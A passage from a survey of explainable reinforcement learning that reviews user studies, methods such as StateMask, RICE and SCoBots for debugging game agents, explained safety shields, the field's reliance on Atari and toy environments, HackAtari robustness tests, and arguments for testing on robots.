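A developer who ranked these explanations by their ratings would have correctly put the video first, but would have put the description of the next action second and the expected rewards last, although people did better with the expected rewards. A sentence such as "the agent will go left" is easy to understand, so people may rate it highly for clarity even though they learn almost nothing about the goal from it. Understanding the expected rewards requires some idea of what a reward is, which probably made them seem harder.

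Confidence in individual answers could be even more misleading. With the description of the next action, people who were "very confident" were right 20.8% of the time, below chance. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers and got about 24% of these right. Confidence matched accuracy better with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

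Ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. In the StarCraft study, people's predictions improved, but their ratings of their own understanding did not change significantly. In the RACCER study, people rated RACCER's explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete than the alternative. These ratings matched their better predictions but not their near-chance results when choosing between agents.

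Xiong and colleagues instead left people out of XRL-Bench, partly because human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive and partly because results vary with the testers' skill. Giving people objective tasks removes much of the reward for persuasiveness, since a convincing but wrong explanation will lead to wrong answers. But these tasks do not measure faithfulness. For example, people would predict the mountain-car agent with the clock well, but for the wrong reason, until someone changed the starting position.

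Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings alongside objective results, because people's opinions affect whether they will use an explanation. Comparing the two can also reveal overconfidence, which an explanation can sometimes correct. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people judged whether an agent had improved after it received feedback, and tended to assume it had. Side-by-side clips of the old and new versions behaving in clearly different ways counteracted this assumption. They led to more accurate judgements than clips chosen in other ways, and people's trust matched the agent's quality more closely.

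## Using explanations to debug and correct agents

The best evidence that explanations help with debugging would be a fault that an explanation exposed, a repair based on that explanation and a measured improvement. Few papers report all three. The evidence is also stronger if the researchers did not know about the fault in advance. Researchers already knew about the hint pixels in Atari games and the coin's fixed position in CoinRun.

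### Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and in the Atari version the game controls the opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents can learn to play well by following the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. They report that nobody had noticed this before, although Pong is one of the field's oldest test games.

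They found the fault with a type of readable agent called a SCoBot, which chooses an action in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. In these experiments, the list came from the game's memory.
2. It calculates relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, using functions that a person wrote.
3. A decision tree uses these properties and relations to choose the action. The researchers first train a small neural network for this step and then distil it with VIPER.

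Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's branches in Pong and saw a decision that depended on the heights of the two paddles, so they examined how the opponent moves. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The game makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

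To test the explanation, the researchers hid the opponent but left it in play. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. A screen without an opponent is also unlike anything in their training, which could have contributed to their failure. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

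Saliency maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect for a good player, so they had not looked suspicious. The maps were not exactly wrong, but they did not show that the agent depended on the opponent's paddle to place its own.

The SCoBot was repaired by removing the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. In normal Pong, a random player averages −20.7 and a human 14.6.

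| Agent | Score in normal Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| Original SCoBot | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot that does not receive the opponent's position | 17.5 | Can still play |

The repaired agent never receives the opponent's position, so hiding the opponent cannot confuse it. It also still learned to win normal games, which is more informative because it shows that the repair did not lower its score.

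Delfosse and colleagues repaired only the readable agents. A developer could try retraining a deep network with the opponent hidden, but would first need a reason to do so, which in this case came from the tree. Someone could also have found the fault without a tree by hiding each moving object in turn. This experiment is small in Pong, where only three objects move, but apparently nobody had tried it. A tree could save many more tests in a game with dozens of objects.

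Removing inputs by hand can also lower an agent's score. In the game Boxing, SCoBots averaged 97.1 points with all their inputs and 69.0 after the researchers removed those they considered unimportant.

### Finding the moments that decide a game

The Pong tree showed which inputs an action depended on. A developer may instead want to know at which point a game was lost. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network to find such moments:

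1. They freeze the agent, so that it no longer learns.
2. At each step, the second network, called the mask network, observes the state. It either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one.
3. They train the mask network to replace many actions while keeping the return as close as possible to the agent's original return.
4. The probability that the mask network lets the agent act is the importance of that state.

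In Pong, random movements do little harm while the ball is flying towards the opponent, so these states get low importance. States in which the ball approaches the agent's paddle get high importance.

Across ten games, the return with the mask differed from the original by 5.2% on average. The mask network also identifies moments that affect the outcome. Making the agent act randomly during the part of each game that the network selected as most important changed the return more than doing so during the parts that three other methods selected. Attacking the Pong agent in only 10% of its steps reduced its win rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for the best of the other methods.

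Using these moments to improve the agent was less successful. Cheng and colleagues replayed games up to the start of the most important part and continued training from there.

| Game | Increase in win rate (percentage points) | Best result with another explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| You Shall Not Pass, a contest between simulated robots | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Connect Four | 2.4 | 2.0 |
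| DouDizhu, a card game | 0.5 | 0.2 |

These comparisons do not show how much the agents would have gained from the same amount of ordinary training.

### Restarting training with RICE

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, later introduced a method for agents whose training has reached a plateau. It also uses a mask network, but with a simpler training goal. The researchers prove that if random actions are on average no better than the agent's own, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones cannot increase its expected return. The mask network can therefore simply maximize the return, with a small bonus for every action it replaces. This change reduced the network's training time by about 17%.

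RICE then continues the agent's training as follows:

1. Run the original agent and find the most important state in the episode.
2. Start a new training episode from that state with probability p, and from the normal starting point otherwise. Values of 0.25 or 0.5 for p generally worked best.
3. Give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, in addition to its normal reward.
4. Update the agent with a standard learning algorithm and repeat.

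The reward in the third step is

R′ = R + λ ‖f(s′) − g(s′)‖²

where R is the normal reward, s′ is the new state and λ sets the size of the bonus. The network f has random parameters that never change, and g learns to imitate it. In states the agent has often visited, g has had plenty of practice and the difference is small. In unfamiliar states the difference is large, so the agent earns more for going there.

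The table gives average rewards for five of the eight main tasks. "Random moments" differs from RICE only in restarting from randomly chosen states, so it is the best comparison for judging the explanation.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | StateMask's restarts | RICE, random moments | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
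| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

RICE had the highest average score in every task, but its explanation contributed almost nothing for the two robots. In Hopper, restarting from the moments the explanation picked scored 15 points higher than restarting from random moments, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The choice of moments mattered more in network defence and driving, where restarting from random moments did worse than ordinary further training.

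StateMask's restarts made the agents worse in these two tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is clear in a security-testing task. The original agent succeeded in 33.8% of attempts. After training only from important moments, it succeeded in 50.8% of attempts that started from such moments, but only 36.2% of those that started from the normal point. Mixing normal starts into the training raised success from the normal starting point to 58.4%, and adding the bonus for unfamiliar states raised it to 68.2%.

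Restarting training from an important state can also teach the agent little. In Pong, the return depends on hitting the ball when it arrives, even if the agent already does so every time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering such states out.

RICE failed on the continuous mountain car task. After a million training steps, the agent still often got stuck at its starting point, so it had visited few states worth restarting from, and RICE did no better than using only the bonus for unfamiliar states. RICE also needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state.

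RICE works without anyone looking at the importance scores. Its gains therefore show that the scores contain useful information about the agent, but not that they help a developer understand the agent.

### A faulty reward

In the security-testing task, the researchers did look at the scores and found a fault they had not known about. The agent repeated one action several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but the mask network rated only the first repetition as important. Ordinary further training had also helped less than they expected. These observations led them to examine the reward function, which another team had written.

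The reward function measured progress since the start of the episode instead of since the previous step. In an invented example, the agent has to reduce a score of 0.9. Its first action reduces the score to 0.6, and repeating the action twice changes nothing. The agent receives a reward of 0.3 after all three actions, although only the first helped. A correct function would give it 0.3, 0 and 0. The researchers also noticed that many rewards during an episode were close to zero, which gave the agent little to learn from.

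They changed the reward to measure progress since the previous step and tripled the rewards given during the episode. A new agent trained with the same settings succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the old reward. In the main comparison, the old agent had reached only 57.5% after further training with RICE.

This is the clearest case here of a developer using an explanation to debug an agent. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is uncertain how much each contributed. A printout of the rewards would have shown the same repetition, but the importance scores gave the researchers a reason to consider it a mistake.

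### Tracing behaviour to training data

An agent's faults can also come from its training experience. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Standard methods assume a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning one early experience can affect all the data the agent collects later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by analysing one round of training at a time. In each round, the agent collects a batch of records with its current policy and then learns from that batch.

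A record contains a state, an action, a reward and an *advantage estimate*, which is how much better the action seems to have been than the agent's average behaviour in that state. The influence of record zᵢ is

Iᵢ = ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, zᵢ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The first gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase f, the quantity to be explained. The second is the direction in which training on this record pushes them. If the directions roughly agree, the product is positive and the record helps to increase f. In an invented example with two parameters, the first gradient is (2, 1). A record that pushes the parameters by (1, 0) has an influence of 2, and one that pushes them by (−1, 1) has an influence of −1.

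The explanation of one decision uses the log probability of that action as f. The explanation of performance uses a batch average that increases when actions with positive advantage estimates become more likely.

Hu and colleagues used the first version to study how a driving agent learned to slow down when close behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, in almost any situation. Later, they came mostly from situations that resembled driving close behind a car, so the agent had begun to generalize between similar states. Near the end of training, most influences were close to zero.

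With the second version, the most harmful records had wrong advantage estimates. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes, some bad moves had positive estimates and some good moves had negative ones. The researchers confirmed this by simulating many continuations from the same states and actions. The performance measure relies on the same estimates, but they argue that it is reasonably reliable as an average even when some records are wrong.

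They then removed harmful records before each round of learning. Across six environments, the agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match normal training, and nearly all of them ended with a higher return. Removing a similar share of records at random made learning much worse than normal, so the benefit came from choosing the right records. The results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried several limits on how many harmful records to remove and reported the best. They also averaged the results over only three runs.

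The same filter worked when training a language model to produce less toxic text. It removed about half the data and cut the total training time to roughly a quarter.

The filter limits the damage from bad estimates but does not correct their cause. The influence scores also do not show what would have happened without a record, because they exclude its effect on the data the agent collects later. *RL-IF* (2026) addresses this by estimating the effect of leaving out a record over several rounds. It divides a record's influence into its effects on learning and on the data the agent samples.

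### Explaining a behaviour the user defines

Hu and colleagues' method explains either one action in one state or overall performance. A developer often wants to explain a habit, such as driving too close to other cars. *BXRL* proposes that the developer first express the habit as a number that depends only on the policy. For tailgating, the measure is

m(π) = average of [1 − π(slow down | o)]

taken over a fixed set of observations o in which the car is close behind another. If the agent slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in three such situations, the measure is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. The developer could then use m in place of f in the influence formula to find the training records that encouraged tailgating. The paper outlines similar changes to SVERL-P and to a method that looks for the smallest change in a policy that would produce a given return.

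It does not implement any of these, so nobody knows yet how useful the explanations would be. The choice of observations can also distort the measure. An agent that overtakes at a distance of 10 metres would get a low score for overtaking if the developer chose only observations at 20 metres.

The paper's own example did not need the new approach. A simulated car first learned to avoid collisions by driving slowly in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose to 85%. It then sped up and crashed more often. Breaking the return into its parts showed that the extra reward for speed was greater than the loss from the additional collisions. A developer could then increase the penalty for collisions.

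### Faults that were visible anyway

Delfosse and colleagues also used SCoBots to correct two other Atari agents, but their faults were obvious without a readable policy. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo. The agents could be seen punching monkeys on the bottom floor instead, because that earns more points. After the researchers added a reward for progress towards the young kangaroo, the agents completed the level and their average score rose from 2,777 to 4,050.

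In Skiing, agents receive the reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, which makes it hard to learn which movements earned it. The original agents averaged −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098. The researchers first tried an extra reward that produced an agent that stopped between the flags and stayed there. They then added a reward for speed, and the final version averaged −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human. The named objects made these rewards easier to write, but the problem could already be seen from the score alone.

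Some studies credit an explanation with an improvement that came from ordinary testing. In *Optimizing Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHAP Explanations*, Sullivan and Longo (2023) wanted to shrink the memory of past experiences that an agent learns from. They report reductions of more than 40% in 18 of 23 simulations, and they produced heatmaps of Shapley values for the different memory sizes. But they chose the sizes by training agents with progressively smaller memories and comparing the rewards, which would have given the same answer without the heatmaps.

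A better test would give two groups of developers the same faulty agent. One group would have explanations, and the other would have only scores, videos and a simulator. None of the studies in this section made this comparison. In the *ACTER* study, explanations did not help non-experts with debugging.

### From explanation to control

#### Editing a readable policy

The most direct way to correct a readable policy is to rewrite part of it. Kohler and colleagues (2024) designed INTERPRETER, a method that turns networks into short tree programs, to allow this. They edited some of the programs to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games.

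In Pong, for example, a program might contain the rule "if the opponent's paddle is higher than mine, move up". A developer could replace "the opponent's paddle" with "the ball" without retraining, whereas Delfosse and colleagues had to retrain their agent. The edited program would still need testing, because its other numbers were chosen to suit the old rule. Hand editing also becomes harder if the same fault affects many branches of a large tree.

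#### Changing a network's activations

Developers can sometimes redirect a neural network without making it readable first. In the 2023 paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that track the cheese's location, and could partly control where the agent went by changing these values as it ran. Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent in a similar way.

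Such an experiment also tests the explanation. If the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, changing them should send the agent somewhere else. Changing them gave only partial control, which suggests that other parts of the network also affect where the agent goes. A developer using this method for safety would need to know when it fails.

#### Explained safety constraints

A *shield* blocks an agent's actions when they are too risky. It does not change the agent's policy, but people may not understand why it blocks an action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore explains the shield instead of the agent.

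To build the shield, they need a model of the environment that gives the probability of each possible next state. The risk of action a in state s over the next h steps is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The risk of a state is the probability of breaking the safety rule even if the agent always takes the safest action from then on. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above a chosen limit. If all the actions are above it, the shield allows only the safest one.

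The explanation has three levels. In the paper's example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the user asks why the car may not keep its speed.

1. The first tree classifies the state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. This state is critical, meaning that only some actions are safe, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. The second tree shows which actions the shield allows. At less than 5 metres, only braking is allowed.
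3. The third tree shows what would follow from the blocked action. If the car kept its speed, it would move to position 5, and from there even braking would not prevent a collision.

The first two trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. They can also be far smaller than the shield, which is normally a table of states and allowed actions.

| Driving task | Size of the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Average nodes in a second tree |
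|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |

Splitting the explanation into levels helps most in the larger tasks. In the smallest task, one seven-node tree is enough. The trees also depend on people to supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest car.

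Rieder and colleagues judged how understandable the trees are by their size and left a user study for later. The shield blocks the same actions whether or not anyone reads the trees, so the explanations do not make the agent safer by themselves. They might help an engineer notice that a safety rule is too strict or that the model of the environment is wrong, but the paper does not test this. The trees also cannot show why the agent chooses one allowed action over another, such as braking instead of changing lanes.

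## Why the field relies on games and other toy environments

Nearly every agent in the previous sections plays a game or solves a small simulated task. Researchers use these *toy environments* because they need few resources to run and are easy to control. Most people who need explanations work with neither games nor grid worlds, so it matters how common these tasks are and how far results from them apply elsewhere.

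### How common they are

Wells and Bednarz sorted the 25 papers in their review by subject. Sixteen used video games, and the only game in more than one paper was Pac-Man. Many of the papers mentioned self-driving cars, but only two involved work on them. Only six included tests of a method on more than one example, and the examples always came from the same domain, such as several games.

Wells and Bednarz judged that all 25 papers used toy examples or case studies deliberately kept small. This is a broad use of "toy", since the papers' examples include StarCraft II, a very complex game, and Pensieve, a system that chooses the quality of real video streams.

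An appendix to Bekkemoen's larger review lists the test environments of each study. The right-hand column shows approximate figures from a hand count of the appendix's 187 entries. A study can appear in several rows.

| Environment | Wells and Bednarz (25 papers) | Bekkemoen (187 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | 16 (64%) | 69 (37%) |
| Grid worlds | 5 (20%) | 36 (19%) |
| Textbook control tasks, such as the mountain car | No separate count | 40 (21%) |
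| Driving | 2 (8%) | 27 (14%) |
| Robots | 4 (16%) | 20 (11%) |

About 114 of Bekkemoen's entries (61%) include at least one game, grid world or control task.

The two reviews selected papers differently, so the fall in the share of video games from 64% to 37% is weak evidence of a change. A comparison within Bekkemoen's list is more reliable. Atari games appear in 21 of the 56 studies published up to 2019 (38%) and in 25 of the 131 published from 2020 (19%). Researchers kept using Atari, but work on other subjects grew faster, including traffic lights, share portfolios, power grids, ship docking and blood glucose. Studies of these subjects usually still rely on a simulator or recorded data, so the smaller share of games does not mean that more agents are being used in the real world.

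Bekkemoen's list ends in 2022. The papers from 2025 and 2026 in earlier sections are not a representative sample, but they show a similar mixture. CausalXRL's tests used Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and two small games, and the goal-identification study used Ms. Pac-Man. The bike-sharing system in RACCER's tests is closer to a practical problem, but it is also a simulation.

### The Atari benchmark

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, on an ordinary computer. An agent normally receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It chooses one of up to 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions with one button. Its reward comes from the game's score.

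The console shows 60 frames per second and agents usually act on every fourth frame, so they make about 15 decisions per second of play. In a common setup, the game also has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which makes it harder to succeed with a memorized sequence of moves. A typical training run of 200 million frames would take about 39 days at normal speed, but the simulator runs much faster.

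*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) calls Atari games by far the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning, and attributes their popularity to their varied challenges and modest computing needs. Another advantage is that researchers did not design the games, so nobody can suspect them of inventing a task to suit their own algorithm.

Explainability researchers have further reasons to use Atari. They can download many trained agents, including ones that already play well. They can also plant a fault in an agent, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels, and check whether an explanation exposes it. Most participants in a user study understand Pac-Man within minutes. By contrast, the developers of DQNViz needed deep learning experts to evaluate their tool and, according to Wells and Bednarz, had three.

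Researchers use grid worlds and control tasks because many methods cannot cope with a large number of states. According to Wells and Bednarz, most authors kept their examples small to avoid this problem. A task with 4 features that each take 10 values has 10,000 states, while one with 10 such features has 10 billion. A method they reviewed, by Hayes and Shah, builds a model of the task to answer questions such as "When do you do this?" It worked on Cart Pole, but Hayes and Shah warned that the states and actions have to be restricted to keep the number of combinations from growing too large.

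Atari games still have this problem because they have an enormous number of possible screens. Methods that work on Atari mostly avoid it by explaining one screen at a time, showing selected clips, or replacing the pixels with a short list of objects.

### What these tasks hide

#### Images with simple objects

Saulières finds that most methods for scoring the features behind a single action use saliency maps, which work only if the agent's state is an image. An agent that controls a power grid receives a list of measurements. A developer can still score each measurement, for example with Shapley values, but blurring a patch of the list makes no sense because neighbouring entries may be unrelated. The scores also lack the main advantage of a saliency map, which is that anyone can recognise the highlighted object, such as the ball in a game.

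Atari screens are easier to explain than most images. Wells and Bednarz describe a method by Iyer and colleagues that finds objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, then maps how important each object is. People who saw these maps were significantly better at predicting a Pac-Man agent's moves. The comparison works because the game draws a ghost almost the same way every time. It would fail on a street camera, because a pedestrian looks different from every angle.

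#### A short list of actions

The question "Why this action and not that one?" is manageable when an agent has only a few actions to choose from. Reward decomposition can then compare the chosen action with each of the others, and RACCER can try every action at each step of its search.

An insulin pump could choose any dose within a range. A patient is unlikely to ask why it gave 4.1 units and not 4.2, and the Q-values of the two doses would be almost the same. Comparing a normal dose with half of it might be useful, but somebody has to choose that comparison. Dividing the range into steps helps with a single dose but not with many simultaneous choices. A heating system for 10 rooms with 5 settings each has 5¹⁰ possible actions, or nearly 10 million. RACCER could not try them all even once, and HIGHLIGHTS is also weak in tasks with many actions.

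#### Rewards that arrive soon

Atari games can last for thousands of steps, but many of them reward the agent every few seconds, so an explanation can cover only the next few seconds and still include the purpose of an action. The expected-reward explanations in the Ms. Pac-Man study covered 40 steps, which is less than three seconds of play if the agent acts on every fourth frame. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor who asks why an agent recommends a drug may need to know what the agent predicts will happen in six months.

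Montezuma's Revenge is a well-known exception among Atari games, because the player has to complete a long series of moves before scoring any points. Wells and Bednarz describe a system by Lyu and colleagues that can summarize an agent's plan for this game as a sequence of subtasks. But an expert first had to supply the symbols used to write the plan, so the explanation relied on knowledge that the agent had not learned itself.

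A method by Ehsan and colleagues also depends on short tasks, because it learns to produce explanations in everyday language from the reasons people give after each move in the game Frogger. Wells and Bednarz point out that collecting these reasons would be laborious for any larger game. The method also needs a task with distinct steps, at which the player can stop to explain.

#### A world that can be replayed

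RACCER and RICE both need a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. A hospital has only the record of what happened to each patient, and cannot return a patient to an earlier state to see what another treatment would have done. Developers could train a model to predict the outcome of that treatment, but errors in the model may then make an explanation wrong, even if the explanation describes the agent accurately.

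### HackAtari: small changes to familiar games

A benchmark that never changes can also hide what an agent has learned. Some of the researchers who found that Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle later built HackAtari, a tool for altering Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory during play. Earlier work had identified which parts of this memory store positions, colours and speeds. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, setting ten values to zero turns all the cars black. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, but only one is useful for altering the game, because the game immediately overwrites any change to the other.

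The first version offered 50 variations of 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on the original games for 10 million frames with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and then tested them on both the original and the altered games. They also trained new agents on the altered games. For each game, at least three people practised on the original and then played both it and the altered game. The table gives average scores.

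| Change | Agent, original game | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
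| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The results for Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man are the most informative because new agents learned the altered versions about as well as the originals, which shows that the changes did not make good play impossible. The old agents failed because they had learned something specific to the original game. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the old Ms. Pac-Man agents had memorized a route instead of learning to navigate.

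Kangaroo is a weaker example. The original agent had earned its points mainly by punching monkeys, and the change removed the monkeys. An agent trained on the altered game also scored zero, because it never found the distant rewarded goal. This is a failure to explore, so it is weak evidence about whether the original agent depended on details of the screen.

#### The larger study

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended HackAtari to more than 224 variations of 33 games. They focused on changes that should make a game easier, or no harder, so that a lower score could not be due to added difficulty. They tested several kinds of agents, most of them downloaded and all trained for 200 million frames. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then an altered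 version for 15 minutes each.

People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' scores fell in most games. The most robust deep network, trained with a method called IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Its original scores were so high, however, that its average across a wider set of altered games still exceeded that of expert humans.

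SCoBots, the tree-based agents that exposed the fault in Pong, lost less than 30% of their performance in nine games. Like other agents that receive a list of objects, they were largely unaffected by changes of colour. But they did much worse after many changes to the rules or movements, so a readable agent can still depend heavily on details of its training game.

The comparison with people exaggerates the difference somewhat. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results show that harmful changes are easy to find, but not how often an arbitrary change would do harm. People also played the altered version last and could keep learning throughout, while the agents received no further training.

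Blüml and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence of shortcuts, meaning that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. This is clearly true in Pong, but an agent could also have learned a sensible rule and failed because the altered screen was unlike anything in its training. A good explanation of the agent's play in the original game should reveal a shortcut, but it could be entirely correct without showing that the agent would fail on unfamiliar screens.

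Both possibilities are a problem for studies that test explanations only on the unchanged game. In normal Pong, for example, the false explanation "the agent follows the ball" predicts the agent's moves nearly as well as the true one.

### In defence of toys

HackAtari also illustrates the best argument for using games, which is that researchers control everything in them. That control let them separate the ball from the opponent's paddle. On a real road, they could not make all the cars black or stop the traffic while leaving everything else unchanged.

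This control can also provide a correct answer against which to judge an explanation. Towers and colleagues knew the goals of their four Ms. Pac-Man agents because they had chosen the rewards. Beechey and Şimşek could measure the error of their approximate Shapley values because they used a small version of Mastermind. Saulières describes a similar test by Wäldchen and colleagues, who let a Connect Four agent see only the squares that an explanation method marked as important and measured how often it still won. For an agent that treats patients, nobody knows the true explanation in advance, and hiding information from the agent to test an explanation could be dangerous.

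Experiments are also easy to repeat in games. Results in reinforcement learning vary from one training run to the next, so a single agent is weak evidence. Kohler and colleagues could compare about 40,000 readable policies because each was quick to produce and test, whereas a company with one trained agent and one factory cannot make such a comparison.

Shared tasks should also make comparisons between methods fairer, and XRL-Bench relies on this. So far, though, such comparisons are rare. Two papers that both use "Atari" may also differ in the game, the training time and whether the agent receives pixels or a list of objects.

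These arguments justify starting with toy environments, but not testing only in them. Bekkemoen notes that a method tested on a game may be intended for something else, and urges researchers to state whom it should help and what question it should answer. Readers could then at least judge whether the game resembles the intended use. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that results from HackAtari may also not apply to more realistic environments, and that future agents could overfit to its particular changes.

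### Which conclusions carry over

A mathematical result proved in a toy environment applies wherever its assumptions hold. Yau and colleagues used a task with only two decisions to prove that the future events an agent expects cannot be determined from its Q-values, and adding more states would not supply the missing information.

Counterexamples found in games can also matter outside them. One Pong agent is enough to refute the claim that a saliency map covering the ball shows that the agent follows the ball. Anyone making the same claim about a self-driving car needs evidence that the problem does not arise there. The added complexity of driving is no reason to expect this, since a street contains many more things that move together than Pong does.

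Successes in toy environments are harder to transfer, because they may depend on something the environment provides. Saulières reports that two rules are enough for a good policy in both the mountain car task and Cart Pole, but that is no reason to expect a short policy for a power grid. A success that depends on having a list of objects, a few actions or a simulator is a reasonable guide only to tasks that share that feature.

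Poor results in a simple environment do not reliably predict poor results in harder ones either. A developer who tested CausalXRL only on Cart Pole would have preferred an ordinary decision tree, which did worse than CausalXRL on the three harder tasks.

Rankings of methods are the least dependable conclusions from toy environments, because they change even from one toy environment to another, as Kohler and colleagues found when they compared types of readable policy.

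User studies have found that people can be confident in a wrong interpretation. This finding will probably hold elsewhere, since it concerns people more than games and has appeared with several kinds of explanation. The size of an explanation's benefit is less likely to carry over, because almost everyone knows that Pac-Man eats dots and avoids ghosts, and can use this knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation. Users of an unfamiliar system might need more help, while experts might need less.

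Researchers can use Atari games to partly test whether a ranking of explanation methods holds across tasks. They could repeat a comparison on several altered versions of the same game, such as versions with different mazes, using the same agents and asking participants the same questions. If the best method varied between versions, researchers would have little reason to expect the original ranking to hold for a different task.

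## The case for moving from Atari games to robotic control

Repeating a study on altered Atari games can show whether its results hold for other games, but not whether they hold for a machine with motors. Some researchers want explanation methods developed and tested on robots. Their case has three premises:

1. A robot can injure people and damage property, so misunderstanding it costs more than misunderstanding a game.
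2. People have to work beside robots, which is safer and more efficient if they can anticipate what the robots will do.
3. A method that works on games may fail on a robot.

The premises come from different papers, several of them by a group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, expect deep reinforcement learning to remain limited to toy problems and stay out of safety-critical work as long as nobody can explain the agents' decisions. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, gives an example of how co-workers benefit. Assembly robots often stop when a person enters their workspace, so a worker who can predict their movements causes fewer stops. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual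 Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, support the third premise by noting that some existing methods struggle to meet the demands of robotics.

The argument depends mostly on whether explanation methods developed on games also work on robots. If they do, someone can accept that robots are dangerous and still think that games are the best place to develop these methods.

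### What changes technically

Gjærum and colleagues list three requirements for explaining robots:

- Explanations for use during live operation must be available in real time.
- The method must handle large, continuous input and output spaces.
- The method must handle large datasets.

The main example is an agent that docks a ship. An Atari agent chooses one of at most 18 actions, while the docking agent sets five continuous controls at once. Two rear thrusters can each turn up to 90 degrees either way and exert between −70 and 100 kilonewtons of force. A front thruster pushes sideways with up to 50 kilonewtons. These controls depend on each other. A thruster's angle has no effect if its force is zero, and many combinations of settings move the ship in the same way. A separate explanation for each control can therefore fail to show the purpose of the agent's actions.

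A researcher can read the ball's exact position from an Atari game's memory, but a robot's sensors give slightly different readings even when nothing moves. An operator may then see an unstable explanation keep changing while the robot stands still, so the stability that XRL-Bench measures is especially important for robots.

The simulators used to train robots' agents also never match the physical robot exactly, so an explanation can describe the policy correctly without showing why the robot failed. Baier and colleagues therefore think people may need explanations of a robot's physical limitations and of differences between its model of the world and reality.

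### A ship that docks in simulation

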